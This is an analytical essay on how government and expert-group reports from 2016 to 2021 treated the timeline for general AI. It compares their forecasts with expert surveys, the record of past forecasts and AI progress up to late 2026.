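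The OECD's principles, which 42 countries signed in May 2019, do not mention general AI, superintelligence or any date. More than 50 experts worked on them between September 2018 and February 2019, while the Commission's experts were arguing over their footnote. Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, be transparent, work safely, and have someone accountable for it. The safety principle requires a system to function properly in normal use, in "foreseeable use or misuse" and in other adverse conditions.

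A principle written at that level covers general AI without naming it, which is a good reason for the omission. Forty-two governments, including the United States, could agree that AI should be safe, but they would have had great difficulty agreeing on what to say about superintelligence. The principle's weakness is the word "foreseeable". A careful company can list most of the ways people might misuse a system with one job, but the list is endless for a system that can do anything a person can do. The principle gave the companies and governments that signed up to it no guidance for that case. Ministers revised the principles in May 2024, partly because of general-purpose AI, and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

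## What the documents had in common, and how much the timeline explains

The official documents from 2016 to 2021 had different authors, lengths and purposes, but each answered or avoided the same few questions about general AI.

| Document | Stated timeline for general AI | Source given for it | Planning horizon | On superintelligence or loss of control | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, report, October 2016 | At least decades; "very unlikely" within 20 years | "Consensus" of experts outside government, with no citation | "Near-to-medium term", with no number of years | Should have little effect on current policy | Planned to monitor milestones; the plan seems to have lapsed |
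| National Science and Technology Council, research plan, October 2016 | "Still decades away", in most researchers' view | None | Open-ended | Wanted research on software that rewrites itself | Kept the heading on long-term safety in 2019 and replaced it in 2023 |
| Government Office for Science, November 2016 | None | None | Three to five years | Nothing | None on general AI |
| JASON, January 2017 | No date; "no present signs" of a revolution | A Stanford panel that looked ahead to 2030 | None stated | Claims of existential threat "at best uninformed" | Advised modest spending on general AI |
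| House of Lords committee, April 2018 | No date; "little to no progress" | One computer scientist | Asked witnesses about 5, 10 and 20 years | The real risks were "far more mundane" | Proposed ethical principles for existing AI |
| European Commission's expert group, April 2019 | No date; the draft had "the very distant future" | None | None stated | One footnote, reporting a disagreement | Wanted regular assessments but assigned them to nobody |
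| OECD, book on AI, June 2019 | "Perhaps sometime during the 21st century" | The OECD's own 2017 report | None stated | General AI would greatly amplify AI's opportunities and risks | None on general AI |
| National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | No date; forecasting "is difficult" | The surprise of GPT-3 | 2025 for adopting AI, a decade for research | Treated more general AI as a research goal | Urged the government to adopt existing AI quickly |
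| UK Government, AI strategy, September 2021 | "Long term" | None | Ten years | Took the risk of non-aligned general AI seriously | Promised monitoring and safety work, without deadlines or a budget |

None of these groups gave its own probability that general AI would arrive by a given year. The White House's advisers quoted a survey with numbers, but they put it in a chapter on monitoring, about fifteen pages after a forecast that it does little to support. Some of the forecasts also relied on earlier ones. JASON relied on the Stanford panel, the OECD repeated its own earlier forecast, and the Congressional Research Service took its "many decades" from the White House. A member of Congress who saw the same forecast in several places might reasonably have assumed that several groups had checked it.

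### Four ways of leaving general AI out

The White House's advisers and JASON's scientists discussed general AI explicitly and gave reasons for setting it aside. Readers who disagreed could dispute those reasons, as Bill Hibbard did within weeks.

GO-Science's paper did not address the arrival of general AI because it looked only three to five years ahead. In the foreword, the minister, Matt Hancock, took a longer view, comparing AI's potential "in our lifetimes" with that of the steam-powered economy of the 19th century.

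An adviser who takes general AI seriously may still leave it out of a document with a short planning horizon. Suppose an official in 2016 believed the survey that the White House quoted and gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, with the yearly chance rising steadily from zero. The chance of arrival would be about 3% within five years, 11% within ten and 38% within twenty. With the same forecast, that official might leave general AI out of a five-year paper, give it a passage in a ten-year strategy and devote a chapter to it in a twenty-year one. Planning horizons may explain some of the difference between the British documents of 2016 and 2021.

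Other groups excluded general AI when they set their scope. The Lords limited their report to narrow AI, and the European experts described all AI development as specific to one domain. In slides for a study of AI, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), a defence research centre, defined AI as systems whose tasks "augment human intelligence" and said it would address "Narrow AI not General AI". Setting that scope did not require a forecast. The definition also makes it easy to miss machines that replace people's thinking instead of adding to it.

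The European expert group did discuss general AI at length, and its footnote was what the two sides could agree on.

A shorter forecast would have changed some of these documents more than others. If the experts had told the White House in 2016 that general AI was ten years away, the paragraph on superintelligence would have lost its main support. GO-Science could have published its paper unchanged, and Lincoln Laboratory could have kept its slide. The Lords would have lost one of their two reasons for leaving general AI out, but could still have argued that narrow AI would affect people sooner. The European group would have had to reopen a quarrel that had lasted until its final meeting. So a belief about timing can directly explain the explicit dismissals. It can explain the other documents only if it also led people to choose a short horizon or a narrow scope. GO-Science, however, seems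 to have chosen its horizon to suit the government's discussions about data.

### Testing the forecast as the cause

JASON's recommendations are the clearest evidence that the forecast mattered. JASON advised a modest budget for general AI because the field was not advancing rapidly, and it found that AI to augment human performance was "closer to real implementation than AGI". It was ranking research partly by how soon the results could be put to use.

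Official attention also rose when forecasts shortened. The Government Office for Science had left out general AI in 2016, but in 2023 it spent six months studying the risks of future systems for *Future risks of frontier AI*, which includes scenarios out to 2030. It used scenarios because, as the UK Government put it, nobody knew what the most advanced models would be able to do. Shorter forecasts might have been enough to explain this attention, but so might either of two other changes. Ministers could now try a fairly general system, ChatGPT, for themselves, and the heads of AI companies were warning them in person.

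Advisers who shared the forecast reached different conclusions, so the forecast did not decide the matter. The National Science and Technology Council's report and its research plan are dated one day apart and give nearly the same forecast. In the report, the council concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. In the plan, it asked for mathematical guarantees that a system's values would survive when the system rewrote itself. The people writing policy saw the long wait as a reason to hold off, while the research officials who wrote the plan saw it as a reason to begin. The plan has only one paragraph on the subject, so this is modest evidence, but the comparison does hold the forecast almost constant.

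The European experts also agreed that general AI was distant, but they argued over whether to mention it. In 2021, British ministers called the risk long-term and promised in the same sentence to take it seriously. GPT-3 had appeared the year before, so they may privately have expected general AI sooner than their predecessors had, but they did not write that.

Advisers with different views of the future could also end up with similar advice, as JASON and the National Security Commission on AI did.

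The White House claimed that its policy would be almost the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. This is poor evidence that the forecast didn't shape the policy, because the claim holds only if superintelligence is far off. The advisers also had an interest in making their advice look robust.

JASON's treatment of self-driving military vehicles suggests that it had objections to general AI besides its distance in time. JASON warned that autonomous ground vehicles for the army would need "at least a decade of challenging work", yet it called them a boon and an area where research could help. It could list specific difficulties, such as misleading lane markings, careless children and windblown garbage cans, so an engineer would know where to start. Nobody could write such a list for general AI, and JASON may have been reacting to that as much as to the length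 of the wait.

These cases suggest that forecasting a distant arrival for general AI allowed officials to neglect it but did not force them to. They don't show whether a forecast of its early arrival would have changed the advice, because none of the groups in the table said it expected general AI soon.

### Where officials got the forecast

Officials mostly took the forecast from AI researchers. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that policy leaders have often deferred to the AI community in this way, for understandable reasons. Governments need the cooperation of the companies and scientists they want to regulate, and most of the public understands little about how the technology works. But Fisher and Severini think experts disagree about the future of AI mainly for reasons that have little to do with technical knowledge. They single out three questions: whether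 intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what path technology follows over the long run.

The advisers' arguments fit this account fairly well. The White House's advisers cited decades of little headway, and Ed Felten cited the steady rise of chess ratings. Both were claims about the path of technological progress, which historians and economists can judge at least as well as computer scientists can. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped start the boom, has gone further and attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

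Fisher and Severini write mainly about the debate of the 2020s, and their argument is weaker for 2016. Forecasts then depended heavily on whether deep learning would keep improving with more data and computing power, and the Stanford panel expected the approach to run into limits. Better advice from historians would not have settled that technical question, but it might have led officials to ask why they should expect the next fifty years to be slow because the last fifty had been.

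Deferring to experts can also lead officials to raise an alarm. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for action because "scientists and experts" had declared AI a threat comparable to nuclear war. According to Fisher and Severini, he glossed over deep divisions among those experts. The White House had done much the same in 2016 when it reported a consensus that general AI was far off. Both conclusions depended on which experts the officials had heard.

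The White House had relied on the expert community for its forecast, and a member of that community then treated the White House report as a corrective to media coverage. In November 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and doubted that superintelligence was a near danger, replied to Dafoe and Russell's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). All three thought the media had misrepresented Nick Bostrom's work, and Etzioni wrote that the White House report had eased that concern to some extent.

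### The missing long-term strategy

The neglect of general AI may be part of a wider lack of long-term planning. Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, compared the White House report with the Commons committee's report and the European Parliament's draft robotics resolution. They found that all three adequately covered ethical, social and economic questions, but none set out a long-term strategy for the kind of society AI should help build. They also thought all three relied on free markets without saying so. In their view, the White House was fitting AI into existing national priorities when it could have used AI as an occasion to revisit them.

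If this is right, forecasts matter less than they seem to, because officials who had not decided what they wanted from AI in 2040 had no plan that general AI could fit into, whenever it was likely to arrive.

But Cath and colleagues did not discuss superintelligence either, although the European draft they reviewed contained Mady Delvaux's warning that people might lose control of their creation. Luciano Floridi, one of the five authors, had called true AI "utterly implausible" the year before. Cath and colleagues wanted governments to plan for the societies of "the next decades", when general AI was possible according to the range of expert opinion the White House gave. They proposed an international council and a guiding principle of human dignity for that period. A long planning horizon is therefore not enough to get general AI discussed, which limits how much the GO-Science paper's short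 horizon can explain. Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, another of the five, later helped write *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), which again judged American and European strategies by their visions of a good society.

In early 2017 Cath and colleagues also doubted that the new Trump administration had the staff or the interest to carry out its predecessor's recommendations. The change of administration probably explains the lapse of the milestone monitoring better than any forecast does, since the people who had planned it were leaving.

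### Doubt with a purpose

People sometimes cast doubt on a danger for reasons other than the evidence. From the 1950s, tobacco companies protected their sales by insisting that the science linking smoking to cancer was unsettled. AI companies had a similar reason to play down superintelligence, because fear of it might bring regulation. Researchers who remembered past funding cuts also had good reason to discourage grand predictions. Britain's main science funder, for example, cut its support for AI after James Lighthill's critical review in 1973.

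Hibbard suspected that the "very smart people" at the White House knew they were underestimating AI's impact and did so "to avoid alarming the public".

There is little evidence that officials set out to reassure the public. Hibbard suspected it but offered no documents. MIRI, which had more reason than most to complain if officials were suppressing the subject, praised the White House for acknowledging the discussion of AI risk. Eric Schmidt had publicly doubted the dangers of superintelligence while he was executive chairman of Google's parent company, yet the commission he chaired declined to call general AI distant. Researchers' interest in calming the public is clearer, since several of the Lords' witnesses admitted to fearing a backlash. That interest gives officials a reason to check the researchers' forecast against other evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

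### Rival explanations and how to test them

Several simpler explanations compete with the timeline. One is that present harms were pressing. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, argues that governments could in theory deal with both present and hypothetical risks, but that limited attention, money and political capital force them to choose. This argument also depends partly on timing, because O'Shaughnessy calls an early superintelligence speculative and leaves room for later evidence to change that. Another explanation is economic competition, since ministers in London and economists in Washington worried about having too little AI. Officials may also have feared ridicule. The White House's advisers noted that science fiction had long told stories about general AI, and JASON complained that its visibility among "futurists, science fiction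 writers, and the public" was out of proportion to its success. Finally, there was no obvious measure to take, and no agency was responsible for general AI. By contrast, the US aviation regulator was preparing for fully autonomous aircraft before it had announced a path to a rule allowing them, because aircraft were its responsibility.

If present harms had crowded out general AI, attention to it should have fallen as those harms grew. But in 2023 both the harms and the attention were growing, and O'Shaughnessy feared that superintelligence would now crowd out everything else. O'Shaughnessy's example was a set of voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies, which covered only models more powerful than any then available. If competition were the cause, the advisers most worried about rivals should have said the least about general AI. The National Security Commission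 on AI was the most worried, yet it devoted a section to more general AI, which it treated as something to build.

If the trouble was fear of ridicule, drafts should contain passages that their writers were later too nervous to keep. European drafters twice removed such passages, but accounts of the expert group's quarrel describe disagreement more than embarrassment. If the trouble was a lack of measures, interest should rise when somebody proposes a concrete one, even if forecasts stay the same. Britain's 2021 strategy may be an example, but it is unclear whose proposals its drafters were following.

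If the timeline was the cause, attention to general AI should change with forecasts even when harms, rivals and proposals stay the same. The years after 2022 are a poor test because all of these changed at once. The earlier years are a better test, but the published texts can't settle the question because they record only the reasons advisers were willing to give. Drafts of the White House report, departments' comments on it and interviews with the officials who set GO-Science's time horizon would show whether anyone proposed saying more about general AI, and how others responded.

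## How "decades away" compares with the forecasts of the time and with events since

The forecast that general AI was decades away can be compared with expert opinion at the time, because researchers had already given numerical estimates in surveys, some of them well before 2016. It can also be compared with what machines have learned to do in the ten years since.

### The survey that the White House quoted

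In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked experts when a machine would be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They called this "high-level machine intelligence" because they thought that existing terms such as "artificial general intelligence" would tie the questionnaire to particular groups. They asked each person for the years by which the chance of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied (31%).

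| Group | Replies | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
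| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The National Science and Technology Council quoted two of the results in October 2016: 80% of respondents expected general AI eventually, and half thought there was at least a 50% chance of it by 2040. It left out the median date by which respondents saw a 10% chance, which was 2022, six years after its report. The earlier date is probably more useful to a government that needs years to prepare.

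The council described the respondents as AI researchers, but only some of them were. The largest group had attended conferences for people who want the field to return to building general AI, and most of those at the philosophy conference did no technical work. The 29 highly cited authors were much closer to the expert community whose consensus the council reported. Coefficient Giving considers them the only sample in such surveys without three common faults, one of which is having no objective rule for choosing respondents. Their median date for even odds was 2050, which conflicted less with the council's forecast than the number the council quoted.

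The averages were much later than the medians because respondents could name any year up to 5000 and a few chose very distant ones. The average date for even odds was 2081. Müller and Bostrom excluded from these figures seven people who said the chance would never reach 50%. The wide spread of answers fits the council's footnote, which gave a range from 2030 to "centuries from now", better than it fits a consensus.

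Older polls gave more support to the view that general AI was far off. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which many prominent AI researchers attended, 100 of the 123 people who voted said that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Simulating human intelligence is a harder test than doing most jobs, since a machine could do a job well without thinking as a person does.

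### A survey taken during the workshops

A larger survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), was under way while the White House held its workshops. It contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The results came out in May 2017, too late for the White House's advisers to cite, but the respondents were colleagues of the researchers whom officials consulted in the summer of 2016.

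Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom. By their definition, it exists when machines, without help, "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance within 9 years (by about 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by about 2061).

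The answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. They asked some respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable. This should happen at about the same time as machines becoming better than people at every task, since such machines could do every job. But these respondents put the 50% date 122 years away, 77 years later than the 50% date for machines that do every task better. Respondents who named the year in which the chance would reach a given level also gave waits about 29% shorter, other things equal, than those who gave the chance for a given year.

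Where respondents had taken their first degree made a larger difference. Those who had studied in Asia expected the machines in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected them in 74. All five White House workshops were in the United States, so officials may have accurately reported what they heard, although it was a poor guide to opinion across the field. Seniority doesn't explain the caution they heard, because survey respondents with long careers or high citation counts didn't tend to give later dates.

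The survey gives some support to the council's views on superintelligence. Half the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances were about even and 29% thought it was likely to be correct. The council had called such an explosion unlikely and perhaps impossible, so its view was closer to that of the first group. The respondents' views on risk were also close to the council's. After reading an argument by Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, about 70% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% said that working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

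### The chance of general AI by 2036

In their covering letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, which means by October 2036. Neither survey gives a figure for that year, but readers can estimate one from the dates both give, which are on either side of 2036 or close to it.

The simplest method is to assume that the chance rises by the same amount every year between the 10% date and the 50% date. For Müller and Bostrom's respondents as a whole, those dates are 2022 and 2040, so the chance rises 40 percentage points in 18 years, or about 2.2 points a year. By 2036, it has risen 31 points, to 41%.

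| Survey and group | 10% date | 50% date | Estimated chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, Greek association | 2020 | 2050 | 31% |
| Müller and Bostrom, philosophy conference | 2023 | 2048 | 31% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 2024 | 2050 | 28% |
| Grace and colleagues, every task | 2025 | 2061 | 22% |
| Grace and colleagues, every job | 2036 | 2138 | 10% |

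The interpolated estimates in the table assume that the probability of arrival rises by the same number of percentage points each year. Assuming instead a constant chance of arrival in each year, if it hasn't already arrived, raises them by only two or three points. A larger weakness is that median dates for three separate questions don't describe any one person's beliefs. The table is a rough guide to what a typical respondent would have said about 2036.

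General AI, in the sense the White House used, falls between the two surveys' definitions: it is harder than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, but easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. On that reading, the researchers' answers imply a chance of between 22% and 41% by 2036, which few people would call "very unlikely". Only the 10% chance they gave to automating every job might fit the phrase, and economists would say that automating every job takes more than general AI.

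The earlier example of a government that needs 15 years to prepare assumed a 10% chance that general AI would arrive by 2031. The most-cited authors' answers imply a chance of about 21%. On that estimate, even a government that started work in 2016 would have had about a one-in-five chance of finishing too late.

### Whether the surveys deserved belief

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, pointed out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading experts and that the general-AI enthusiasts had been the most eager to reply. He ran his own survey partly to correct this problem. Grace and colleagues report that his respondents gave later median dates for even odds, 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

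Sceptics may also have refused to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To check whether such refusals had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the most-cited group. Three then answered. The two from the most-cited group expected the machines earlier than that group's median, but two people are too few to show whether sceptics were less likely to reply.

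If all 71 of the most-cited authors who did not answer had put the chance by 2036 at 5%, averaging their answers with the 28% from those who did answer would lower the figure for the whole group to about 12%. The letter looks reasonable on that assumption, but the assumption requires all 71 to have been firm sceptics.

Another poll seemed to back the White House, but it was about superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people, rather than general AI. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive, and nearly all who replied said in more than 25 years or never. Someone could answer "more than 25 years" and still expect general AI in fifteen. Walsh found the two polls hard to compare, but said their answers look similar if Etzioni's question is read as asking when the chance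 of superintelligence reaches 90%.

Forecasts did not move earlier immediately after the letter. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that, using the question format of earlier surveys, the median date for a 50% chance of general AI was 2057, compared with 2035 to 2050 in those surveys. The stricter definition used in 2016 probably explains much of the difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a survey in late 2019 found a 50% chance by 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though that change could easily be chance. Machine learning experts therefore gave officials no reason to shorten their forecast between 2016 and 2019.

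Researchers' forecasts moved earlier after ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late-2023 survey in which the median date for a 50% chance was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Near-term estimates changed much less. Respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027, and interpolating between the two dates gives about 28% by 2036, compared with 22% in the 2016 survey. The date for a 10% chance of automating every job was 2037, a year later than in 2016. The letter's "very unlikely" was therefore about as far from researchers' answers in 2016 as in 2023.

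### The record of earlier forecasts

The council's other defence was that nobody forecasts AI well. Citing a review of 95 predictions, it reported that most had put general AI within the next 20 years. Armstrong and Sotala, who assembled the figures, found a weaker pattern in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, but it held only 34 of the 95 predictions, and predictions were often 50 years apart.

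The review's finding that experts had predicted no differently from other people rested on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. With the groups sorted properly, 54% of predictions by people working on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The other researchers placed general AI more than 75 years ahead in 23% of their predictions. Grace published the correction in May 2016, five months before the council's report. The council had not cited the faulty comparison, but the corrected figures would have served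 it better than the line about 20 years, because they suggest that other AI researchers were less likely than people working on general AI to predict early dates.

Armstrong and Sotala gave a more lasting reason for doubt. People learn to predict well when they soon find out whether they were right, but someone who forecasts general AI may wait decades to find out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished work that needs only effort and money, which managers can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture. They thought no mathematician would try to predict when it would be proved. A proof found with AI settled the conjecture in November 2026.

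The council also cited a finding by the Tauri Group, a consultancy that studied old technology forecasts for the Pentagon, that predictions more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, kept the 2,092 that were specific enough to judge, and could check 1,055 against later events. Forecasts that extended a measured trend were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

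*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), a journal article from the same line of research, found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, but that the most accurate way to predict when was from trends. It also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it. The White House had asked experts when general AI would arrive, a question they answer less well. It had also assumed that any error would be towards optimism, which the general forecasting record did not support.

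AI may be a special case. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* finds that predictions lean towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and to publish their predictions. That is a fair reason to add some years to AI researchers' forecasts, but it doesn't justify a floor of 20 years, and AI Impacts still considers the predictions fairly informative.

There is little good evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies that measured it and found almost none. Most old forecasts were too vague to check and came without odds. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the comparison with random guessing in the Tauri Group's studies, which weakens the coin-flip finding.

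Holdren and Smith's letter has the same faults, since "very unlikely" has no number. If it meant 5%, the letter can be compared with the most-cited authors' 28% using the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts. The score is the squared gap between the stated chance and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If general AI arrives by October 2036, the letter scores 0.90 and the 28% forecast scores 0.52. If it doesn't, the letter scores almost zero and the 28% forecast scores 0.08. The letter is therefore the better forecast on average only if the true chance in 2016 was below about one in six.

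### What became of the three milestones

Researchers had told the White House to watch for three signs: a machine that could apply what it learned in one task to others, a single method that could do the work of several, and a system that could handle broad, loosely defined work, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does.

The council's example of transfer between tasks was a translation program that could quickly learn new languages or write poetry. GPT-3 came close to this in 2020, when it could translate or write verse after seeing a few examples. Today's chatbots do both on request, in dozens of languages, without separate training for each task. Any officials still tracking the council's list of milestones should have reported this one in 2020. But the regular reports the council had planned seem to have lapsed by then, and the National Security Commission on AI later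 overlooked how general GPT-3 was.

The merging of methods took longer, and a reasonable official could have declared this milestone passed in 2018, 2020 or 2022. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, for translation. Within about five years, other researchers had used it for images, speech, computer code and the shapes of proteins. By November 2026 it had reached robotics. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026).

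No company seems to have shown a robot that matches a person across the whole range of housework. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. That is impressive for a model not designed to control a robot, but too unreliable for a kitchen. Robots do better in factories, because sorting known parts at a fixed station is much easier than tidying a stranger's bathroom. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

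The researchers whom Grace and colleagues polled in 2016 expected almost the opposite order:

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | No robot seems to have matched the worker |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Done |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | Done by 2023, when pupils were handing in such essays |
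| Do mathematical research fit for top journals | 2059 | AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

The prize problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), although other mathematicians dispute the credit. The survey's milestone also required machines to choose which theorems to prove, and people had posed this one. Even so, the forecast was off by about 33 years. The same respondents forecast translation and essay writing well, and their errors were not all in one direction. They expected machines to fold laundry before writing essays, and to do research mathematics long after both.

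An official who watched for the robot, one of the council's three signs, would still have been waiting at the end of 2026, even though machines were already doing some of the hardest intellectual work that people do. Transfer between tasks was the best warning of the three, and it came only four years after the council listed it.

### Official advice after ChatGPT

British advice changed within months of ChatGPT's release. In May 2023 Patrick Vallance, who had been chief scientific adviser after Mark Walport, told MPs that AI could affect jobs as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and urged the government to prepare early. He also raised the problem of AI systems doing things nobody expected. Neither Vallance nor Walport's 2016 paper gave a date for general AI.

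The Government Office for Science went further that October in *Future risks of frontier AI*, published a week before Britain's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It judged that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, though it reported that many experts thought such a threat very unlikely. The White House's advisers had held much the same view of the odds in 2016 and set the danger aside, but the British office concluded that the government should study it. The Lords had asked in 2018 for a global summit, and the one ministers held at Bletchley was about the most advanced systems.

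The government also set up a body, now called the AI Security Institute, to do what the council had recommended in 2016. It tests leading models for dangerous abilities, so officials no longer depend only on what companies choose to tell them. The United States has a counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose more exact milestones. They want governments to prepare for several possible dates, including early ones, and to agree beforehand on events that would make them reconsider, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or AI doing more than half of AI research. Officials can check these events far more easily than the merging of methods. The researchers also argue that yearly assessments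 would be too slow if such abilities arrive in the late 2020s. The US advisory committee on AI need only report every three years. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND study, while people directed, checked and revised it.

The evaluation group METR already measures something close to the first event. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about May 2027. An official who began to prepare only when the trend became clear would have about six months before then.

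### The forecasts of 2026

Forecasters disagree as widely in 2026 as in 2016, but the dates they give are much earlier. In the RAND study, Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, and that the heads of some AI companies expect general AI within one to four years. Different definitions explain part of the disagreement, but even people who have the same training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data disagree.

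The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end of the range of forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company, so a mistake in that estimate would change the whole forecast.

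The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) puts a similar milestone more than twenty years later. It asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, said 2047. This bar is higher than the White House's, which requires general AI only to match a typical person. The panel answered in April and May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and METR's latest measurements, so some members would probably give earlier dates now.

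In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan focus more on the effects of AI progress than on its date. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those abilities. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on work that people can check and on open-ended work. If they are right, a government could be wrong about the date and still have time to adapt its labour market and public services. Their argument is less reassuring about a system that escapes human control, because its effects need not depend on organisations adopting it, although they do want governments to strengthen society's defences.

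If the AI Futures Project is right, general AI will arrive about eight years before the end of the 20 years covered by Holdren and Smith's forecast. If the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, it could still arrive after October 2036, which would make the White House's "decades" accurate. Even then, "very unlikely" would not have been a good description of the odds in 2016, when the surveys suggested about one chance in four. People may also disagree in 2036 about whether general AI has arrived, because the letter gave no test for "broadly-applicable intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans", and a machine that can prove theorems but can't clean a bathroom would meet only some readings of that phrase.
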